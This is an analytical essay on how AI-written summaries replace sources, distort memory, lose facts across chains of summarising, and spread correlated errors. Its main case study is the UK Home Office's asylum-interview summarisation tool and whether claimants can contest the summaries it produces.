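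A summary's design can still push readers toward the source or away from it. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* compares summaries that recap a video's facts with ones that withhold key information, which leaves viewers a reason to watch. That may suit a video platform, but a briefing that withheld the exemption to draw readers to the source would do serious harm. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes an approach that institutions could copy more safely. Its software summarises only the academic sources a user has saved, and writes a new summary from whatever the user moves into a group. The user's corrections carry over into each new version. People who use the tool as intended keep working with their sources, though they could also just read the bullet points.

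### Whether readers open the source

The best measurements of substitution come from web search. In 2024, Google began placing AI Overviews, short AI-written answers, above many of its search results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview on only 1% of visits to those pages.

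They also clicked on ordinary results less often than people who saw no Overview. That doesn't prove the Overviews were responsible, because Google shows them more often for some searches than for others. Somebody who asks how many feet are in a mile is likely to get one and has little reason to read further. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for the wording of searches and each person's habits. But they collected the results pages in April, so some of the Overviews they counted may not have appeared when people searched in March.

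A randomised experiment removes most of this doubt. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 US users in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The table compares what happened with and without Overviews. Its row for the experiment covers only searches for which Google produced an Overview, whether or not the user saw it.

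| Measurement | Date | With Overview | Without Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a click on a search result (Chapekis and colleagues) | March 2025 | 8% | 15% |
| Visits that ended the browsing session (Chapekis and colleagues) | March 2025 | 26% | 16% |
| Clicks on unpaid results per search (Agarwal and Sen) | January to February 2026 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

The Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38%, which Agarwal (2026) later revised to 39.8%. In searches that produced no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as we would expect if the Overviews caused the difference. The effect was concentrated in searches where the Overview was at the top of the page.

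Substitution was partial, since roughly three-fifths of the clicks remained. It also began before AI. Even without an Overview, people in the 2025 study did not click a result in 85% of their visits, though some of them searched again or went to another site.

Agarwal and Sen found that hiding the Overviews did not change how satisfied people were or how easy they felt it was to find information. Publishers can reasonably take this to mean that the Overviews add little, but it also means that people who opened fewer sources did not feel they were missing anything. The survey did not test whether their answers were right, so we don't know how often they were missing something.

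People's accounts of their own clicking are unreliable. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey for the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body with an obvious interest in the subject. In the survey, 34% of people said they would click on at least one media link in a Google search with an Overview, and 26% of ChatGPT users said the same about a ChatGPT answer. The 34% is far above the 1% that Chapekis and colleagues found, though the survey questions differ from what they measured. A manager who asks staff whether they check the sources behind their summaries may also get an overestimate.

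Publishers' total traffic has fallen by a smaller percentage than clicks on results pages that show an Overview. Reeves reports that referrals to premium UK publishers fell by an average of 7.1% in the first half of 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which publishers' referrals from Google fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. The browsing data imply a similar decline. If Overviews appear in 18% of searches and cut the click rate on those searches from 15% to 8%, total clicks fall by about 8%. Agarwal and Sen found Overviews in 42% of searches in early 2026, so the effect on publishers has probably grown.

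An AI answer can sometimes broaden what people read. The Washington Post tested one on its site in October and November 2024, before launching the feature to everyone. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed 37,561 readers, 10,922 of whom saw an AI answer citing up to five Post articles above the usual search results. The researchers concluded that the answers spread readers' collective attention more widely and increased the amount of information they had in common. Having more information in common could help a committee, whose members need to discuss the same facts, but more of them would also pick up any mistake in the answer.

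None of these people had a duty to read the source. A legislator does, at least in principle, and a bill with page numbers is easier to check than an unfamiliar website. But page numbers like those in Zachary Florman's bill summaries help only if someone looks up the page, and the figures still give a rough sense of how likely it is that nobody does. If each of the nine members had an independent 8% chance of opening the bill, there would be a 47% chance (0.92⁹) that none of them did. With a 1% chance each, it would be 91%.

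### Readers who distrust the summary

A summary can influence readers who don't trust it. In the experiment behind *First Impressions* (2026), people read AI summaries alongside other users' reviews. Most were sceptical of the summaries, ranked them below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such. A warning label would do little for these readers, who were already suspicious but didn't notice the effect.

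*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found a similar influence on opinions about four publicly debated topics. People who read a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to the summary's position than people who saw no summary did. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle, but intentions and policy preferences did not.

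The most important comparison for substitution is between people who read the summary and people who read the source. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports one such comparison from the University of California, San Diego. After reading AI summaries of product reviews, 83.7% of participants said they would buy the product, compared with 52.3% of those who read the original reviews. The summaries apparently made the products look better than the reviews did, and a gap of 31 percentage points is large enough to change the result of most votes. The finding doesn't show that AI summaries make everything look better, since reviews are an unusual kind of document and buying is an unusual kind of decision.

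### Misleading summaries and memory

All these readers knew about the subject only from what they read. People who attended a meeting or saw an accident ought to be much harder to mislead, because they can compare the summary with their own memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether people make that comparison.

The researchers began by measuring how well models summarise a simple event. They used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The only important difference was that one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. They asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, five times per model for each clip. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, a summary omitted 51.6% of the details the researchers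 had listed as central, and 60% of the summaries added something that wasn't in the clip.

These numbers are striking but are weak evidence of how models summarise documents. They come from two clips, one prompt and two models, one of which is a small, cheap version of Gemini. A collision also lasts only a moment, so the models may have failed to detect it rather than detected it and left it out. A model given a written statement that "the car hit the pedestrian" would be very unlikely to omit that from a 300-word summary. The result is more relevant to police forces that want AI to describe camera footage than to legislatures that want it to condense bills.

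The memory experiment is relevant to both. Sim and colleagues recruited US adults online, and 328 completed both sessions and passed the attention checks. Each person watched one of the clips and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary of it that described the road sign either correctly or incorrectly. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original clip.

| Group | Correct about the road sign |
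|---|---|
| Read an accurate summary | 83.6% |
| Read a misleading summary | 44.8% |
| Read a misleading summary and believed AI wrote it | 46.3% |
| Read a misleading summary and believed a professional transcriber wrote it | 43.4% |

The odds of a correct answer were about six times as high after an accurate summary as after a misleading one. Participants generally remembered the clip, averaging 91.4% on the other 11 questions, according to Khusainov's (2026) article about the study for the Russian site Medical Insider. Neither being told that AI had written the summary nor how much participants trusted AI made a significant difference.

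The researchers inserted the wrong road sign by editing AI-written summaries, as SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out. The experiment therefore measures what an error does once it is in a summary, not how often models make such errors.

The gap of 39 points also combines two effects. Everyone read a summary that named a sign, so the accurate summaries may have refreshed people's memories, as accurate notes do, while the misleading ones damaged them. If people who read no summary would have scored 65%, for example, the misleading summaries would have lowered scores by about 20 points and the accurate ones would have raised them by about 19. The experiment had no group that read no summary, so the size of each effect is unknown.

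It is also unclear whether the participants' memories changed. Some may have remembered the stop sign, seen "yield sign" in the summary and assumed they were mistaken. Others may have forgotten the sign and guessed, since 44.8% isn't far from the 50% that guessing would produce. For an institution the result is much the same either way, because a witness who could have corrected the error repeats it instead.

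Psychologists have known about this for decades as the misinformation effect. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 series of experiments by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, in which 1,242 people saw slides of a similar accident and some later received false information about the sign. The false information misled people more when it came just before the test than when it came straight after the slides. Someone who rereads last month's meeting notes on the way into the next meeting is likewise more vulnerable to any errors in them.

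The effect isn't always this strong. PsyPost reports an experiment in which misleading AI summaries produced only slightly more false memories than no intervention, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot that slipped the same kind of misinformation into a conversation had a larger effect. The size of the effect probably depends on what people saw, how long ago they saw it and how prominent the false detail was, so not every error in meeting notes will mislead half the people who attended.

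Many plans for using AI safely depend on such people. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, note that police increasingly use AI to write incident reports. The officer who was there is the obvious person to correct the report, but reading it may weaken their ability to do so. An officer who wrote down the main facts first would at least have something to compare it with.

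A group is more likely than one person to notice an error in a summary. Suppose nine people agree at a meeting that inspectors will test generators every month, but the AI writes "every year" in the notes. If the notes misled them as often as the summaries misled the participants in the experiment, about four of the nine would still give the right answer, though some only by guessing. The error would probably come up, but those four would be contradicting five colleagues and the only written account, and they would need a recording to settle it.

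### When only the notes survive

In many firms, software now transcribes calls, an LLM turns each transcript into a page of notes, and everyone invited to the call receives the notes. Someone may later add them to the firm's searchable internal knowledge base. When a new employee asks an AI assistant why the firm dropped a supplier, the assistant answers from the notes. By then, the firm may have deleted the recording under its retention rules, and the people on the call may have left.

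Notes can replace a recording without anyone deciding that they should. A firm deletes old recordings to save money or protect privacy, which is often sensible, and keeps the notes because they are short and useful. It is unclear how often this leaves the notes as the only account of a decision. Profeti and Pinzauti (2026), in a master's thesis on AI summaries that stay in use alongside their sources at work, consider the mechanisms linking effects on memory to professional decisions under-specified.

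At the omission rates Zhong and colleagues measured, the notes of a meeting with 30 points worth keeping would miss between two and six of them. People can still find the missing points in the recording, though doing so is inconvenient. Once the firm deletes the recording, those points remain only in people's memories, which fade and which the notes may have altered.

Errors can also enter before the summary is written. John Loeppky complained in ITPro that AI transcription software reports things that nobody said. This is one journalist's anecdote, but if a transcript does contain an invented remark, an LLM can summarise the transcript faithfully and still repeat it. A checker who compares the summary with the transcript will find that the two agree. To catch the mistake, the checker would need the audio, which is usually the largest file and likely to be deleted early.

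A firm that discovers an error after deleting the recording can remove the note but can't repair it. *StateWise* (2026) shows this with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and store notes for later use. The researchers corrupted one stored record in each of 150 test cases and left everything else the same. The agents completed fewer tasks and took more unsafe actions. Deleting the bad record reduced the harm but left the agents without information they needed to finish. People would probably cope better because, unlike an agent, they can ask a colleague what was in the original note, as long as somebody still remembers.

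### Summaries of summaries

Notes in an archive often become the source for further summaries. A transcript becomes meeting notes, the notes become two lines in a weekly digest, and the digest becomes part of a briefing that a director acts on. Chatbots that remember their users can work similarly. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a model wrote a summary after each session by combining the latest conversation with its previous summary. It never reread the older conversations, so a detail left out of one summary could return only if the user mentioned it again.

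Information theory has a result about such chains called the data-processing inequality. It uses a quantity called mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, measured in bits. If a decision depends on the source only through the summary, then:

I(source; decision) ≤ I(source; summary)

A decision made from the summary alone can't reflect more about the source than the summary does. A better model at the second step can make the summary clearer and remove its contradictions, but it can't recover what the first step lost.

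Suppose half of all bills like the generator bill contain an exemption. Before reading anything, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether a particular bill has one. Suppose also that each step in a chain has a 90% chance of passing on a mention of the exemption and never invents one.

| Summarising steps | Chance that a real exemption is still mentioned | Information about whether there is one |
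|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 bit |
| 1 | 90% | 0.76 bits |
| 2 | 81% | 0.62 bits |
| 3 | 73% | 0.52 bits |
| 4 | 66% | 0.45 bits |

After four steps, about a third of the exemptions are gone (0.9⁴ = 0.656). More than half of the information is also lost, because a reader who sees no exemption can no longer be confident that none exists.

The calculation assumes that every fact is equally likely to be lost at every step. But the facts that survive the first summary are probably the ones that models and people consider important, so they are more likely to survive the next. The loss rate would then be high at first and lower later. It also depends on the length of each summary. A page of notes can be rewritten as another page without losing anything, but reducing it to two lines must leave something out.

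The inequality applies only if later steps use only the summary. A director who has read the bill or gets a phone call from a care-home owner has information from outside the summary, so the decision can reflect facts that every summary omitted. A model might also predict that small homes are exempt because similar bills often exempt them. The prediction may be right, but it is based on other bills and would be the same if this one had no exemption.

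### What experiments with chains have found

Researchers have tested chains by feeding models their own output. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly used translation, passing a text through one or more languages and models and comparing the result with the original. Distortion built up along the chain and was generally greater when the chain was longer or included more languages or models. Restrictive instructions and a lower temperature reduced the distortion.

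*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models paraphrase a text and then paraphrase their own versions, up to five times. With medical texts, the expressed certainty kept rising, so more of the later versions sounded surer than the original. This is worse than random changes, which would partly cancel out, because most of the changes made claims stronger. A health minister could read that a treatment reduces falls when the original finding was only that it may.

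The two studies differ on whether setting the temperature to zero makes summaries more accurate. In the second, it increased the distortion of certainty by 9% to 20%, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee had found that it made overgeneralised conclusions much less common. An institution therefore can't assume that a low temperature will keep its summaries accurate, and should test the setting on the kind of error it cares about.

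Neither experiment tests the figure of 66%. Translating or paraphrasing a text doesn't require a model to shorten it, so these experiments measure how much a model distorts a text when it has room to keep everything. A chain of summaries also cuts material at each step, so it should lose more facts. Research cited in *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that people, too, preserve some aspects of a story and alter others when they retell it. AI mainly makes it cheap to add steps, so an office that would never have paid someone to summarize its summaries can now have that done every morning.

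Stored summaries can also deteriorate by contradicting each other. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested a chatbot memory system that stores summaries but cannot reconcile new information with old. The researchers expect it to get worse as contradictions accumulate. A firm's knowledge base has the same weakness if it holds notes from both the decision to choose a supplier and the decision to drop it, with nothing to show which stands. Even so, the summaries matched the factual recall of the off-the-shelf memory systems in the study and made the chatbot less prone to telling users what they wanted to hear, so a well-designed summary can be a better memory than the alternatives.

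Repeated summarising differs from model collapse, which happens when developers train new models on text that older models wrote. Over several generations, the models lose the rarer kinds of text and produce a narrower range of output. Because the model itself has changed, everything it writes is affected. Repeated summarising changes only the text, so the model that wrote the fourth summary in a chain could still summarise the original transcript well, provided the transcript still exists and someone supplies it.

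### Whether anyone knows to look

An obvious objection is that most originals still exist. Storage is cheap, legislatures keep their bills, and the UK tool that summarises asylum interviews for caseworkers doesn't delete the transcripts. On this view, summaries rarely replace sources in the archive, and people who read only the summary can still go back to the source, so institutions have little to worry about.

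The objection is right about archives that keep everything, but it is weaker on attention, because someone has to suspect a problem before opening the original. For a missing fact to come to light, the original must exist, somebody must have a reason to look, and that person must find the right passage. If the chances of these are 95%, 5% and 80%, the overall chance is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.80, or 3.8%. Perfect storage would raise it only to 4%, while doubling the chance that somebody looks would raise it to 7.6%.

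Stored originals are most useful when an outside event, such as a blackout, lawsuit or audit, gives people a reason to read them. If a blackout hit a 25-bed home with no generator, reporters would find page 47 within a day. The bill on file would then show legislators what they had passed and help them amend the law, but they would already have voted, and some residents might already have been harmed.

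AI also makes it much faster to check the source. A member who gives a model the full text and asks "Does this bill exempt anyone?" has a good chance of getting a correct answer within seconds, since current models are good at finding a specific passage in a long input. Asking a few standard questions like this about the bill, rather than its summary, would have caught the exemption. These questions work for gaps that somebody can anticipate, such as exemptions, costs and start dates. The person most likely to notice any other omission is often the one who said what was left out or the one it affects, but she can only notice it if she sees the summary.

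## Contestability: who can check and correct a summary in courts and asylum decisions

A summary is contestable if the people it affects can see it, compare it with the record and get its mistakes corrected. Suppose a woman seeking asylum says in her interview that police came to her brother's house looking for her a week after she fled. The official deciding her claim gets an AI summary that leaves this out. If she never sees the summary, she doesn't know there is anything to correct. If she sees it but has no transcript of the interview, she can't prove what she said. If she has both but nobody has to respond to her correction, the official can still decide the claim without considering the police visit.

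Contestability is separate from accuracy. A summary with three errors does little harm if the claimant can correct them before the decision, but if summaries can't be contested, a tool that gets 95 in 100 right still leaves five people with errors they can't fix. Contestability also requires more than disclosure. Telling the woman that AI summarised her interview would let her ask for a copy, but it would not show her what the summary left out.

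### Why adjudication depends on it

Legislators who pass a bad law can amend it, and they hear from constituents and reporters as well as from their own staff. An official deciding an asylum claim often has little evidence about the claimant beyond her own account, and a wrong refusal can send her back to the people she fled. Courts and tribunals therefore generally let the parties answer the material a decision is based on.

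In an asylum case from 2000, the English judge Stephen Sedley wrote that decision-makers must take everything material into account. He added that any specialist knowledge of their own "must of course be disclosed". In March 2026, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The opinion quotes Sedley's passage in its case against AI summaries of asylum interviews.

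Adjudicators don't give the parties their private aids, such as a highlighted copy of a witness statement, because the decision is supposed to rest on the statement itself. A claimant's right to see an AI summary therefore depends partly on whether the official uses it only to navigate the transcript or, in practice, relies on it in place of the transcript.

### The Home Office tool

Caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decide asylum claims. The ministry's Asylum Case Summarisation tool gives them LLM summaries of interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

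The Home Office piloted the tool for two eight-week periods in 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. In a survey with 26 responses, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information.

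Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had missing information. The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions made with and without the tool, found a similar proportion sound in each group, and concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. Because specialists had removed those summaries, the review doesn't show what happens when caseworkers receive them.

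The pilot version gave no page references. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some said they saved little time as a result. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, but the ministry's other asylum tool, which searches information about claimants' home countries, did supply them in its pilot.

In a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum*, Alex Norris (2026), then the minister for border security and asylum, said the summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026. In another answer, dated the same day as the first, he described it as not yet fully operational, perhaps because some caseworkers were still waiting for it. When an MP asked what would stop flawed summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He did not describe any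 screening like the pilot's.

Claimants have no part in checking or correcting the summaries. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office gives them no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. The Home Office had said in response to an earlier information request that it would not tell claimants about the summaries because the tool is only an additional aid and caseworkers still have to review the full transcript.

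| Person | Can see the summary? | Can compare it with the transcript? | Can get it corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | No | No | No, only the transcript |
| Caseworker | Yes | Yes, though the pilot version had no page references | Can disregard it or report it |
| Home Office specialist | Yes, for a sample | Yes | Can fail it |

The process excludes one person in the table, the claimant. She is the best placed to notice that the police visit is missing, because only she knows what she said without looking it up.

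### The checks since April

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports what the ministry has since disclosed about its checks. Specialists reviewed 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. Any summary that fails or is flagged goes to a second review. Of the 56 summaries that had one, 30 failed the second review.

The 139 passes and 45 failures add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. Reviewers may have flagged some of them without passing or failing them. If all 45 failures went to the second review, 11 of the 56 summaries there were not among the failures. Those 11 could be among the missing 19, which would still leave eight unexplained. The failure rate depends on how we count the missing summaries and on which review we believe.

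| How to count | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the second review | 30 ÷ 203 | 15% |
| Failed the first review | 45 ÷ 203 | 22% |
| Failed the first review, leaving out the 19 | 45 ÷ 184 | 24% |
| Failed the first review, counting the 19 as failures | 64 ÷ 203 | 32% |

The 15% is based on two reviews, but that doesn't necessarily make it the best estimate. The second review covers only summaries that the first reviewer failed or somebody flagged. Summaries that the first reviewer wrongly passed and nobody flagged are never rechecked, so the second review mostly lowers the rate.

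Every figure in the table is above the pilot's 9%, as Open Rights Group points out, but the standard has changed, so this doesn't establish that the tool has got worse. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. On the current form, reviewers score five criteria, but a summary fails only if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency with the transcript. A summary can't fail because of a poor score for relevance, the criterion that covers whether it left out the most important facts.

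So a reviewer could notice that the police visit was missing, mark the summary down for relevance and still pass it. A reviewer could also decide that a summary without the central facts is no use for getting to know the case, so the rule may be less lax than it sounds. But each reviewer would then have to catch omissions under a heading that doesn't mention them, and checks are already more likely to miss omissions than any other kind of error.

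The number of unchecked summaries is uncertain because the Home Office hasn't said how many the tool produced. Open Rights Group estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of them from April to July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that this assumes about 70,000 cases in four months. That seems high, since only 62,171 cases were waiting for an initial decision at the end of September 2025. The monthly totals behind the estimate may count some cases more than once. Whatever the total, checking 203 summaries can indicate how often summaries fail, if the sample is large enough, but it can't protect claimants whose summaries nobody checked.

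Illingworth found that the inbox where caseworkers report bad summaries received seven messages in four months. If the tool had produced just 2,000 summaries in that time and 15% were flawed, caseworkers would have had about 300 to report. Most people don't report every fault they work around, so the low count doesn't prove that caseworkers missed the errors, but it does mean the inbox is a weak check.

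### Whether caseworkers still read everything

The government answers most of these criticisms by saying that the summary only orients the caseworker, who then reads the transcript. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the tools help caseworkers navigate interview records and "cannot be used in isolation". If caseworkers do read the transcript, a summary that omits the police visit does limited damage, because they will reach page 41 anyway.

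Critics reply that the ministry's own figures count against it. Illingworth argues that caseworkers save the 23 minutes on reviewing transcripts only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. The legal opinion similarly argues that caseworkers would save hardly any time if they had to check every summary against the whole transcript, and that they therefore probably rely on the summaries to a material extent.

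This argument is good but not conclusive. If 23 minutes is 32% of the review time, caseworkers without the tool took about 72 minutes and those with it about 49. At 250 words a minute, a caseworker would need 48 minutes to read a long transcript of, say, 12,000 words. Caseworkers with a summary might therefore have read the whole transcript once, while the others reread parts of it to work out how the story fitted together. But those with a summary might also have skimmed the transcript. The average is consistent with either explanation, and it is based on times that caseworkers recorded themselves.

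None of the 11 users the Home Office interviewed for the pilot thought the summary had influenced their decisions. That doesn't settle the question either, because people are poor judges of such influence, as the experiment with summaries of user reviews showed. A caseworker who reads the summary first may form a view of what the claim is about and then read page 41 less carefully.

Working conditions make asylum caseworkers more likely to skim. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the government's borders inspector found compressed training, limited quality checks and a management focus on productivity in asylum casework. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42.2%, and they had typically stayed about 11 months. Caseworkers who are new and behind on cases have more reason than most to trust a summary.

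The ministry does check whether caseworkers considered all the documents in a claim. A finished decision can show that a caseworker overlooked a medical report, but it is a poor guide to whether they read page 41. The decision might leave out the police visit because the caseworker thought it unimportant or because they never read about it. A direct test would be to give caseworkers old cases with summaries that omit a decisive fact, then count how many find it in the transcript. That would cost little, and a good result would support the government's position much more strongly than another assurance from a minister.

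### The legal opinion

The opinion that Open Rights Group published in March 2026 relies on the legal requirement that officials consider every material fact. It emphasises that the tool writes new text when it could have indexed the existing text. An index might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as mentioning torture. The caseworker would then have to read the claimant's own words, and an omission from the index would be easier to correct because no new text would replace the missing passage.

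From this the authors draw several legal conclusions:

- **Relevant evidence.** If a caseworker relies on a summary that has filtered out a material fact, the decision may be unlawful because the caseworker did not take that fact into account.
- **Errors of fact.** If a summary misstates the claimant's account and the caseworker adopts the mistake, a court could overturn the decision for that reason.
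- **Enquiry.** A public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself. The authors think this requires the Home Office to measure how accurate the tool is and how it affects decisions.
- **Fairness.** Claimants have a right to know that the ministry is using AI on their claims and how, and to receive the summary. Withholding this is "likely to be unlawful".
- **Data protection.** A summary of someone's interview is personal data, so it breaches the rules if it is inaccurate and she has no way to correct it.

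The points about evidence and errors of fact are only as strong as the evidence that some caseworkers rely on the summary instead of the transcript. The fairness and data-protection arguments require less evidence, because an inaccurate summary of the woman's interview is an inaccurate document about her even if the caseworker ignores it.

The opinion is advice to a campaign group that wants the tools withdrawn, not a ruling, and it relies on the little that was public before the rollout. It also seems to misread the pilot's quality check, describing it as a comparison of how many claims had the same outcome in each group. According to the evaluation, assessors decided whether each decision was sound, which is a better test. The opinion's wider criticism still holds, because the assessors didn't measure how often summaries omitted material facts.

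The paper adds that bad decisions cost money, citing a newspaper's estimate of £4,000 per asylum appeal. If a caseworker's time costs £30 an hour, the 23 minutes saved per case are worth £11.50, so one extra appeal would cancel the savings from about 350 cases. A tool could easily cause extra appeals at that rate, and a pilot of 334 cases would not detect them.

Outsiders have obtained little of the evidence needed to test these claims. The Home Office won't publish the instructions it gives the model, citing security and the risk of abuse. Illingworth reports that five of Open Rights Group's ten information requests failed on grounds of cost. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the ministry was entitled to withhold material about its evaluation of the pilots. The courts service and the prosecution service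 have entered their summarising tools in the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office hasn't entered this one, though it says it is completing its records retrospectively.

The tool may face more scrutiny. Bot Mutiny, relaying WIRED's reporting, says the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspections. An inspection could show how reliable the tool is in general, but it would come too late for claimants whose cases the ministry has already decided.

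### What an appeal can put right

A claimant still has ways to correct errors caused by a bad summary. She can correct the interview transcript. If the Home Office refuses her claim, it has to give the decision in writing, and she can usually appeal to a judge. Suppose the refusal letter says there is no sign that the police are still interested in her. Her lawyer can point to the contrary evidence on page 41, whether the mistake came from a summary, a tired caseworker or both.

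Bhavya Johari, a law lecturer, takes a much bleaker view in a June 2026 post on the Refugee Law Initiative's blog, arguing that if neither the claimant nor her lawyer knows the summary exists, the right of appeal is "formally present but substantively void". This goes too far for errors that show up in the refusal letter, but is more convincing for those that don't. For example, a letter might say only that the claimant's account lacked detail. If the caseworker thought so because the summary had left the detail out, her lawyer would have to defend the whole account without knowing what had gone wrong.

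Appeals also take months, during which the claimant lives with the refusal, and they depend on her finding help and meeting deadlines. Showing her the summary before the decision would be quicker, but there are practical objections. Many claimants would need an interpreter, and some might dispute accurate sentences or add to their story. The ministry could limit this by considering only corrections that cite a passage in the transcript, though reviewing those could still use up much of the 23 minutes.

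European Union law comes closer to requiring safeguards. The EU's AI Act classes systems that help officials examine asylum applications as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight for them. But in May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone those requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. Johari notes that the EU's data-protection law already gives people rights to access and correct their data. Those rights are hard to use when people haven't been told that a document exists.

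### Summaries for judges

Judges have long used digests that the parties never see, including the pooled clerks' memos at the US Supreme Court. In December 2023, the judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance that listed summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, so long as judges took care that the summary was accurate. The guidance did not recommend AI for legal research or analysis. Courts elsewhere are still working out their rules. Salyzyn (2026) reports in *Summarize This?* that the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines on AI in October 2026, a month after several Quebec courts issued their own.

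Summarising can look low-risk because the source is already in the court's file and the judge still makes the decision. The Home Office says much the same about its caseworkers. The legal opinion, though very critical of the asylum tool, accepts that a summary could be invaluable to a busy judge managing a case with a great deal of correspondence. Much of that correspondence is likely to be marginal. More importantly, there will probably be a hearing at which lawyers can direct the judge to a letter the summary missed or correct a misunderstanding.

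The risk therefore depends heavily on when the judge reads the summary. If the judge reads it before a hearing and then asks a question based on a false premise, a lawyer can correct the premise immediately, even without knowing where it came from. If the judge reads it while writing the judgment, nobody is there to object. A summary of three days of testimony might be more useful at that stage, but a mistake in it would probably end up in the decision uncorrected. The asylum summary resembles this riskier use, because the caseworker reads it after the claimant has finished speaking.

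Courts make some decisions without a hearing. Supreme Court clerks, for example, write memos to help the justices choose which cases to take, and the Court rejects most petitions at that stage. The parties can't correct a bad memo, whether a clerk or an AI wrote it. Courts accept that risk partly because they can't hear everyone, and an AI summary used the same way would need to be about as reliable as a clerk's memo.

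### Invented citations

Most reports of AI errors in court concern lawyers citing cases that don't exist, not faulty summaries. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which involved such citations, the UK's Upper Tribunal warned that lawyers who sign a statement about the authorities they cite should ordinarily expect a referral to their regulator if any prove false.

An invented citation is a serious failure, but courts are well equipped to catch it. The opposing lawyer and the judge can look the case up in a public database within minutes, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to. The lawyer who cited it has signed the filing and has to answer for it. An error in a summary of a real document is harder to expose. Only people who have the document can check the summary, and they have to read the relevant part. If the summary stays inside a judge's chambers or a ministry,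 people outside won't know there is anything to check.

Some errors fall between the two. A lawyer who trusts an AI summary of a judgment might cite a real case for something it never decided. This error takes longer to find than an invented case because somebody has to read the judgment, but the judgment is public and both sides have the document that makes the claim about it.

The fact that news coverage is mostly about invented citations is therefore weak evidence that faulty summaries are rare. The woman's lawyer could quickly expose an invented precedent, but she would learn that the police visit was missing from the summary only if the refusal letter happened to include the claim that nobody was looking for her client.

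## Correlated error: how one mistake reaches many readers

Errors are correlated when different readers or models tend to make the same mistakes about the same items. A bad summary of an asylum interview misleads one caseworker about one claimant, but correlated errors affect many readers at once.

Suppose ten state offices each need to know whether the generator bill exempts anyone, and each has a 10% chance of missing the exemption. If staff in every office read the bill independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all rely on one summary that has a 10% chance of omitting the exemption, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten.

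Sharing one summary raises the chance that all ten offices are misled, though the average number misled is one either way (10 × 0.1). If the offices read independently, there is a 93% chance that no more than two miss the exemption. If they share a summary, there is a 90% chance that none miss it and a 10% chance that all ten do.

In most real cases, some misses have a common cause, such as a model that all ten offices use, and the rest are independent. The table keeps each office's chance of missing the exemption at 10% and varies how much of that chance comes from the common cause.

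| Share of each office's misses due to the common cause | Chance that all ten miss it | Chance that none do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 35% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 38% |
| 50% | 1 in 20 | 55% |
| 100% | 1 in 10 | 90% |

A common cause behind just 1% of misses makes total failure ten million times as likely.

The last column supports sharing one summary. If ten regional offices each have to apply the law correctly and a mistake in any of them would cause a lawsuit, a shared summary is better because it gives them a 90% chance of having no mistakes, compared with 35% if they read independently. But if any office that spots the exemption can warn the others, independent reading is much safer, because the exemption is missed only if all ten offices miss it.

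### The effective number of readers

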